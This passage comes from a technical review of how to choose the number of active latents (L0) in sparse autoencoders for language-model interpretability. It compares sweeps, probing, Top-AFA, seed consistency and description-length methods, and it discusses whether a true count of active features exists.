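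Paraphrase stability can change a great deal at the same L0. Adding a loss term that trains the SAE to rank active latents above their closest competitors on the paraphrase raised the share of rare latents that stay active under paraphrase from 58.5 to 70.7 percent at $k = 128$, and from 46.7 to 55.5 percent on a separate set of texts. The pattern also varied between models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share fell only from 98.7 to 92.9 percent when $k$ went from 32 to 128 and the dictionary grew fourfold. On GPT-2, the best $k$ for paraphrase stability was the lowest one tested, and an even lower one might have done better. This does not show that GPT-2 has 32 or fewer features active per token.

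### Estimating activity from the length of an activation

The sweeps all require training many SAEs. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, instead tried to work out how much feature activity an activation contains from its length alone. If the activation is a sum of features with directions of length one, its squared length is

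$$\lVert x \rVert^2 = \sum_i s_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} s_i s_j \langle v_i, v_j \rangle .$$

When the directions are at right angles, the second sum is zero and the squared length equals the sum of the squared feature strengths. This is Pythagoras's theorem. When they overlap slightly, the two should be close. Lee and colleagues prove that if there are $h$ features and no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, then

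$$\frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{1+\mu(h-1)} \;\le\; \sum_i s_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{1-\mu(h-1)} .$$

The upper limit makes sense only if $\mu$ is less than $1/(h-1)$. For the paper's GPT-2 SAEs, which have 12,288 latents, $\mu$ would have to be below 0.00008. But the Welch bound from earlier implies that 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.035, more than 400 times that threshold. The same bound makes $\mu(h-1)$ at least 1 whenever there are more directions than dimensions. The theorem therefore gives no upper limit for any model with superposition, which is the case it was meant for. In the GPT-2 example, the lower limit is at most about 1/430 of the squared length, which is too low to be useful.

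The approximation can still be good where the theorem gives no useful bound, because the bound has to cover the worst possible overlaps. If the directions were random and the active features equally strong, the squared length in 768 dimensions would typically be within about 5 percent of the sum of squares, however many features were active. Positive and negative overlaps would mostly cancel. They wouldn't cancel if features that occur together tended to have similar directions. For example, with 200 active features of strength 1 and an overlap of 0.05 between every pair, the squared length would be 2,190 instead of 200.

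Converting the sum of squares to a count is a bigger problem. Lee and colleagues note that the two are equal if every feature has strength 0 or 1. Otherwise they can differ greatly. The vector has the same length whether a sum of 100 comes from one feature of strength 10, 100 features of strength 1, or 400 features of strength 0.5.

### Top-AFA and the L0 it chooses

Lee and colleagues turned the estimate into an activation rule called Top-AFA, short for approximate feature activation. For each input, the SAE adds latents from strongest to weakest until the norm of their values (the square root of the sum of squares) is as close as possible to the norm of the activation. The number of latents added is the L0 for that input, so nobody has to choose $k$.

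Token A from the earlier example has positive scores of 3.1, 1.7, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. If all decoder directions have length one, the combined length is 3.10 with one latent, 3.54 with two, 3.65 with three, and only slightly more with four or five. Top-AFA keeps two latents if the activation has a length of 3.5, three if the length is 3.6, and five if it is 3.7. A 6 percent increase in length raises the count from two to five because weak latents add so little. The rule is therefore least reliable for weak latents, which are also the ones least certain to be features.

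Training adds a loss term, the squared difference between the two lengths, and the researcher has to set its weight. On layer 6 of GPT-2, an SAE with a weight of 1/128 had an L0 of 315, while one with a weight of 1/16 had an L0 of 2,344. On layers 7 and 8, the same range of weights gave L0s between 1,534 and 2,419. Top-AFA thus replaces one setting with another that still strongly affects L0. Lee and colleagues recommend a weight of 1/32, which is common for auxiliary losses, but say it is an open question why other weights work less well.

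At the recommended weight, L0 was between 2,037 and 2,104, well over twice the number of dimensions in GPT-2's activations. With more active latents than dimensions, the same latents can reconstruct an activation in infinitely many ways, so training may match the required length without changing the reconstruction. The low reconstruction error of these SAEs isn't evidence that their L0 is correct either, because BatchTopK reached practically the same error with half as many active latents on layer 6, where Top-AFA's error was 0.00016 at an L0 of 2,037.

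*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) included Top-AFA in a comparison of SAE designs without fixing its L0 in advance. Its L0 settled at about 1,184, while the researchers had set most of the other SAEs to values near 380. Top-AFA's L0 varied by only about 25 across five training runs, but this consistency doesn't show that the value is correct. The researchers chose the target of 380, so it isn't a competing estimate. The data were image embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, so these results aren't direct evidence about language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also remark that Top-AFA seems to produce L0s much higher than people usually consider practical.

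### Whether the methods agree

The table shows the L0 that each approach favours.

| Approach | Model and layer | Favoured L0 |
|---|---|---|
| $c_{\text{dec}}$, BatchTopK | Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | near 200 |
| $c_{\text{dec}}$, BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | bend near 200, minimum in the flat range above it |
| $c_{\text{dec}}$, BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | about 200 |
| $c_{\text{dec}}$, JumpReLU | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 250 to 300 |
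| Sparse probing, over 100 tasks | the same layers | near the bend in $c_{\text{dec}}$ |
| First-letter accuracy | Gemma Scope, early layers | 25 to 50 |
| First-letter accuracy | Gemma Scope, later layers | 50 to 100 |
| Paraphrase stability of rare latents | GPT-2, layer 8 | 32, the lowest tested |
| Top-AFA | GPT-2, layers 6 to 8 | 315 to 2,419, depending on a loss weight |

Many of these rows involve different models, so differences between them aren't always contradictions. It would be odd, though, if GPT-2 small had 2,000 features active per token and the much larger Gemma 2 2B had 200. The clearest conflict is within Gemma 2 2B, where the best L0 for first-letter accuracy differs by a factor of two or more from the best L0 for the broader set of probing tasks. This fits the suspicion that different latents need different cut-offs, in which case each set of concepts has its own best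 L0.

The agreement between $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing is the best evidence for a value near 200, since probing uses labels and $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't. But blending makes both worse when L0 is low, because blended latents overlap more and classify concepts less well. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that blending becomes serious below about 200 in these SAEs. It is much weaker evidence about the correct value, because above 200 the curves flatten out or depend on the SAE design.

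Probing can fail to detect that L0 is too high. If a latent has a value of 5 when its feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent, a classifier can set a cut-off between the two and identify the feature perfectly. But the latent is active on every token, so it always adds one to L0. An SAE full of such latents would do very well at probing while its L0 greatly overstated the number of active features. This may be part of the reason JumpReLU SAEs still probe well at high L0.

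Accuracy can also peak at an L0 that is too low. Suppose every latent has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 at the most accurate setting. By the earlier formula for L0, each latent is then active two-thirds as often as its feature, so an L0 of 200 would correspond to 300 active features.

The sweeps are more informative as a lower bound on the number of active features. If $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises at an L0 of 100 because the SAE has too few active latents, then more than 100 of the features it could represent are active on a typical token. The same conclusion would follow if absorption caused the rise, since absorption also means that one latent stands for several features. But Delisle and Tan found that a single direction dominates the activations in the middle layers of many models. If many latents contained some of that direction, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise even if few features were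 active, and the lower bound would not follow. Removing the dominant direction from the activations and repeating the sweep would show whether the bend stays near 200.

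## Whether a true number of active features exists

The methods compared in the last section favour L0s from 32 to more than 2,000. Some of them may be wrong, but language models may also have no single number of active features.

### The case for a true count

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reason that if an activation is a sum of feature directions, each with its own strength, then some number of those strengths are above zero on any given token, whether or not anyone knows the directions. The lack of a list of these directions for real models makes the number hard to measure but does not make it undefined.

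The list of features could even be infinite, as in the LessWrong exchange on the subject, provided that only a few are active at once. That depends on how quickly features become rare, because the average number active is the sum of the features' probabilities of being active. If the $i$-th most common feature has probability $1/i^2$, the sum never exceeds 1.65. If the probability is $1/i$, the sum has no limit but grows slowly, from 14.4 for a million features to 21.3 for a billion. The frequencies of latents in published SAEs roughly follow this second pattern. If features do too, a list a thousand times longer would add only about seven active features per token.

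Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that a wrong L0 affects steering with SAEs, in which researchers add a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If the latent blends several features, steering adds all of them at once. The result may be a combination that never occurs in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. A blended latent can also contain a negative amount of a feature, which may not correspond to any concept. They suspect this helps explain why steering with SAEs often gives disappointing results.

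All of this assumes that features are either present or absent, as they are in the synthetic data but may not be in a language model.

### Where to stop counting

Suppose an activation's features are at right angles and have strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on without end. The squared length of the activation is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{i^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.645 .$$

The ten strongest features account for 94.2 percent of it, and the hundred strongest account for 99.4 percent. The table shows how many features count as active under several reasonable rules.

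| Rule | Active features |
|---|---|
| Strength of at least 0.1 | 10 |
| Strength of at least 0.01 | 100 |
| Strength of at least 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Enough features for 90% of the squared length | 6 |
| Enough features for 99% | 61 |
| Enough features for 99.9% | 608 |

The strengths fall smoothly, so the activation gives no reason to choose one of these rules over another. The same problem would arise for a JumpReLU SAE with the right directions. With a penalty of $\lambda$, its cut-off is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so it would have about $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ active latents, and a penalty a hundred times weaker would give a count ten times higher.

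The problem disappears if the strengths have a clear gap, as they do in the synthetic data where JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0. There is little evidence on whether language models have such a gap, and Huang and colleagues saw no sign of one in GPT-2.

A weighted count avoids the cut-off. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses entropy to measure how many features a network has in use, much as economists use it to measure how concentrated a portfolio is. In the usual form of such a measure, $q_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total and the effective number of features is

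$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\right).$$

Ten equally strong features give an effective number of exactly ten, and very weak features add almost nothing. In the example above, the effective number is 5.1 if the shares come from squared strengths. If they come from the strengths themselves, it is about 40 when the list stops at 100 features and about 180 when it stops at 1,000. The researcher must choose how to weight the features instead of choosing a cut-off, and the result depends just as heavily on that choice.

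### L0 as a practical setting

Some researchers think the right L0 depends on what the SAE is for. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat latents as units for explaining a model to people, and derive five requirements from that purpose. Four concern the match between latents and concepts: no duplicates, no missing concepts, one concept per latent and no dead latents. The fifth, a low L0, has a separate justification. A dictionary could match a set of concepts perfectly and still have thousands of latents active on one input, but nobody could use an explanation that long. On this account, a low L0 reflects the limits of human readers, so it isn't an estimate of anything in the model.

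The set of concepts is also partly a matter of choice. Zhang and Wang define the ideal number of latents relative to a chosen level of detail. Someone studying grammar might want one latent for punctuation, while someone studying how a model writes code might want separate latents for brackets and semicolons.

A 2024 forum discussion of Anthropic's SAEs raised further doubts about the common rule of thumb at the time, an L0 of 20 to 100. One researcher replied that the "true L0" might be very high, that latents with low values might contribute too little to the reconstruction to matter in practice, and that the right value might depend on the model's size or the length of the text. He suggested testing this by removing weak latents after training. These were suggestions rather than findings, but the example with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 shows why they are plausible. Increasing the feature count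 tenfold there, from 10 to 100, hardly affects the reconstruction, because the ninety added features together carry only 5 percent of the squared length.

Zhang and Wang measured how unevenly activity is spread across latents in hundreds of real SAEs, each with 4,000 to 128,000 latents. They added up the values of all active latents on each input. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8 percent of the total, and the top thirty 13.0 percent. In some SAEs, the top ten supplied more than 30 percent. SAEs with lower L0 tended to depend more heavily on a few dominant latents. On GPT-2 small, this held for 17 of the 18 combinations of design and dictionary size.

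Some of that trend is arithmetic, because each latent's share tends to rise when fewer latents are active. Still, Zhang and Wang reasonably ask whether a lower L0 breaks activations into finer units or only turns off minor latents and shifts more onto the dominant ones. They supplement L0 with a sparsity measure that accounts for the latents' values.

The weakness of the practical view is that an L0 that gives readable results can still give inaccurate latents. If an L0 of 50 makes latents blend correlated features, the reader gets a short list of misleading descriptions. A researcher can avoid this by training at a higher L0 and showing only the strongest latents on each token. The researcher can then choose any list length, but the training L0 still has to suit the activations.

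### Latents that break into parts

Other researchers doubt that there are basic units to count. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent contains something the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now represents it twice. They couldn't test every combination, so they classified latents by the similarity between each decoder direction and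 its closest match in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2, they treated a latent as new if this similarity was below 0.7. They swapped the remaining latents for their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" expanded a GPT-2 SAE from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings, each time adding new latents from a larger SAE and replacing existing latents with overlapping ones from that SAE. Adding new latents raised L0. Replacing overlapping ones lowered it on average, because the larger SAE represented the same information with fewer active latents. Both steps improved reconstruction on average. L0 can therefore stay almost constant as a dictionary grows, even when wider coverage raises it substantially, because more specific latents can lower it by a similar amount.

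A meta-SAE was trained on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents to test whether those latents can be broken down further. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four per direction. A latent for rugby, for example, broke down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. As a check on these breakdowns, GPT-4o-mini was given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

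The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 percent of a random direction in 768 dimensions, so the latents share much structure. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, so latents in the larger SAE look largely like combinations of latents in a smaller one. The smaller SAE's latents may be combinations too, and if every level breaks down into another, no level gives the correct count.

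However, an example in the paper also supports the view that a true number exists. In it, a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE with six latents uses two of them for a blue square, while a larger SAE with a latent for each of the nine combinations uses one. The correct count is still two, one colour and one shape. Someone who believes in a true L0 would expect wide, sparse SAEs to learn combinations like these. The experiments show that the latents of existing SAEs aren't basic units and that making SAEs larger is unlikely to fix this, but they leave open whether the model has basic units. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

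### Training runs that disagree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one latent in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized average similarity. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions, and called a latent shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

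Only 30 percent of latents were shared between runs in SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent in SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M. When the comparison on Pythia covered nine runs instead of two, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in only one run. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest available match in another run was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations and shouldn't be read as a complete list of the features a model uses.

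These results are less direct evidence about the number of active features. Two TopK SAEs trained with the same $k$ but different seeds have nearly the same L0, even if completely different latents are active in each. The 30 percent figure also counts every latent equally, although frequent latents contribute far more to L0 than rare ones. On Pythia, the most frequent latents usually appeared in every run and the rarest in only one, though some latents without partners were also quite frequent. Among the latents active on a typical token, the share with a partner in the other run could therefore be well above 42 percent.

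Choosing L0 by agreement between runs doesn't work either. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as $k$ rose, so this would mean choosing the lowest $k$, where blending is likely to be worst. Agreement also fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

That result suggests that the disagreement comes partly from the method. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* attributes it to several features of SAE design, including the encoder. Finding the best few directions to describe an activation is a hard search problem even when the dictionary is known, and an encoder that computes one weighted sum per latent may be too simple to solve it. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a separate search for each activation. Their method recovered the dictionary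 almost perfectly across 16 synthetic settings. On four sets of vision and language data, it made dictionaries 17.6 percent more consistent between seeds and latent values 35.9 percent more consistent, relative to the average of six SAE designs. The training method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* also gave more consistent latents than TopK, and Delisle and Tan got a much larger gain among their most important latents by adding a penalty.

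Differences between seeds therefore don't yet show that a model has no definite features. Perfect agreement wouldn't settle the question either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* constructs a dictionary for which two encoders are equally accurate but activate different latents on some inputs, though it doesn't show that trained SAEs have such a dictionary. The paper treats agreement between runs as a minimum requirement for finding true features, since a method that gives a different answer each time can't be reliably finding the right one.

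### Circles and other shapes

The count also depends on each feature being a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for features that need more than one. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two that never occur together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, a location would reduce to two features. Dog breeds never occur together, so "breed" would reduce to one feature per breed.

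By this standard, the days of the week looked irreducible. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent them in a circle, in calendar order, and found similar circles for the months of the year. They also changed activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that these models use the circles for calculations such as adding days to a weekday.

An SAE with only two latents for a circle representing the days of the week would need both to be active for most days. A sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE is likely to learn many latents around the circle instead, and a single day might add one, two or several to L0.

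Multidimensional features are a serious problem for L0, but less so for the idea of a true count. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of irreducible features, each of which may have several dimensions. The number of these features active on a token would still be well defined, with the circle that represents the days of the week counting as one feature. L0 would match that number only if each active feature had exactly one active latent.

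In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) question whether the weekday circle is a single continuous feature. They moved an early-layer activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed, and the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They also tested whether the gaps between days represent the time of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving it in a direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one or two hours.

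These findings suggest seven separate states, which are easier to count than a continuous ring because exactly one is active for each weekday. An SAE could still give the wrong count. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours, so an activation for Tuesday has a component of 0.62 along the Monday and Wednesday directions. An SAE with these seven directions and no cut-off above zero would have three active latents for Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, and other properties, such as numbers or colours, may behave differently.

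### Counting bits instead of latents

Description length offers a way to choose L0 without knowing the features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to specify which latents are active and what their values are. With a dictionary of $D$ latents and $B$ bits for each value, this takes at most about

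$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest fixing an acceptable error, training SAEs that meet it, and choosing the one that needs the fewest bits. Reducing L0 lowers the number of latents to specify, but it usually requires a larger dictionary, which makes each one more expensive.

The table applies the formula to three ways of describing an activation in GPT-2 small, with $B = 7$.

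| Description | Values sent | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| The raw activation | 768 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

The raw activation needs no bits to specify which entries are active, because the sender transmits them all. For the last row, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. The SAE still gives the shortest description, but the comparison favours it somewhat because it loses 7 percent of the variance and the other two lose none.

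One test of the approach used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and compared SAEs with different sizes and L0s but the same squared error of 0.0150. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide SAEs with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits from the training data. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. The result is appealing because most people would choose strokes as the natural parts of a digit, and the method was not given strokes as a target.

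Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing L0 at a fixed size changes the error. Researchers must also choose how much error to accept. In the example with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on, accepting an error of 10 percent gives 6 features, and accepting 0.1 percent gives 608.

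Letting the dictionary size vary doesn't guarantee an answer either. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs predicts which combinations of dictionary size and $k$ have the same error, so we can calculate the bits for each. The table shows the results for a predicted error of 0.356, again with $B = 7$.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 88 | 2,112 |
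| 1,048,576 | 32 | 864 |
| about 10 million | 16 | about 480 |

The description is still getting shorter at 10 million latents, not far below the largest dictionary Gao and colleagues trained. Within that range, minimizing description length would always favor the widest SAE available, so the L0 would depend on the researcher's computing power. The calculation leaves out the information needed to send the decoder, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do for large datasets, and treats all latents as equally likely. Using the latents' real frequencies would shorten all three descriptions and could change the comparison.

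### Active features and independent features

L0 counts every feature that is present, even if the presence of one makes another almost certain. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that an SAE can represent two features, A and B, with two latents or with three: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. The table compares these representations for features that are each present in 10 percent of inputs.

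| | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with both features | 1% | 8% |
| Average number of active features | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0 with two latents | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bits with two latents | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| L0 with three latents | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits with three latents | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Minimizing L0 selects three latents whether the features are independent or correlated. Minimizing description length selects two latents when the features are independent, which gives the correct count, and three when they are correlated, which gives a count 40 percent too low. The SAE with the shortest description can therefore have the wrong L0 even when the data has a true number of active features.

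The number of active features is the same in both columns, but the correlated pair carries less information. Stating which of the two features are present takes at least 0.94 bits on average when they are independent and 0.68 bits when they are correlated. "Canada" is a more extreme case. It has four active features, but all four follow from which word it is, so the number of independent facts is closer to one.

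Interference in superposition depends on how many features are active, even if some of them predict others, while the number of independent facts matters more for how briefly someone could describe what the model represents. Engels and colleagues' definition of a feature also depends on independence, since two properties that no rotation can separate count as one two-dimensional feature.

### Where the views part

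Someone who wants readable explanations and someone who wants to find the features the model itself uses can prefer different L0s without contradicting each other. They disagree only if one of them also claims that the model has no true number of active features.

That claim depends partly on whether a feature's effect on the model's output is all-or-nothing. A researcher could test this by adapting the method of Gupta and colleagues, raising one feature's strength slowly from zero and recording how the output changes. If the output jumped at some strength, that strength would be a cut-off based on the model's behavior, but if it changed smoothly, any cut-off would be the researcher's choice. Different features could give different results, since whether a word starts with S is a yes-or-no matter while the anger in a sentence comes in degrees. If the results did differ, a true count would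 exist only for some kinds of features.

The count also depends on whether a combination such as "blue square" is a feature in its own right. If later layers use "blue" and "square" separately, the count is two, but if some part of the model responds only to the two together, the combination is arguably a third feature. Researchers can test this for one pair at a time by removing each direction and measuring the effect, as Chanin and colleagues did for the word "short", but nobody has done it for enough pairs to correct an L0 value.

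The views also differ on what SAE failures show. Seed dependence and latents that split into parts are strong evidence against a true count only if a good SAE would find the model's features whenever they exist. In the synthetic experiments, SAEs often miss features that are known to be present, which undermines that assumption.
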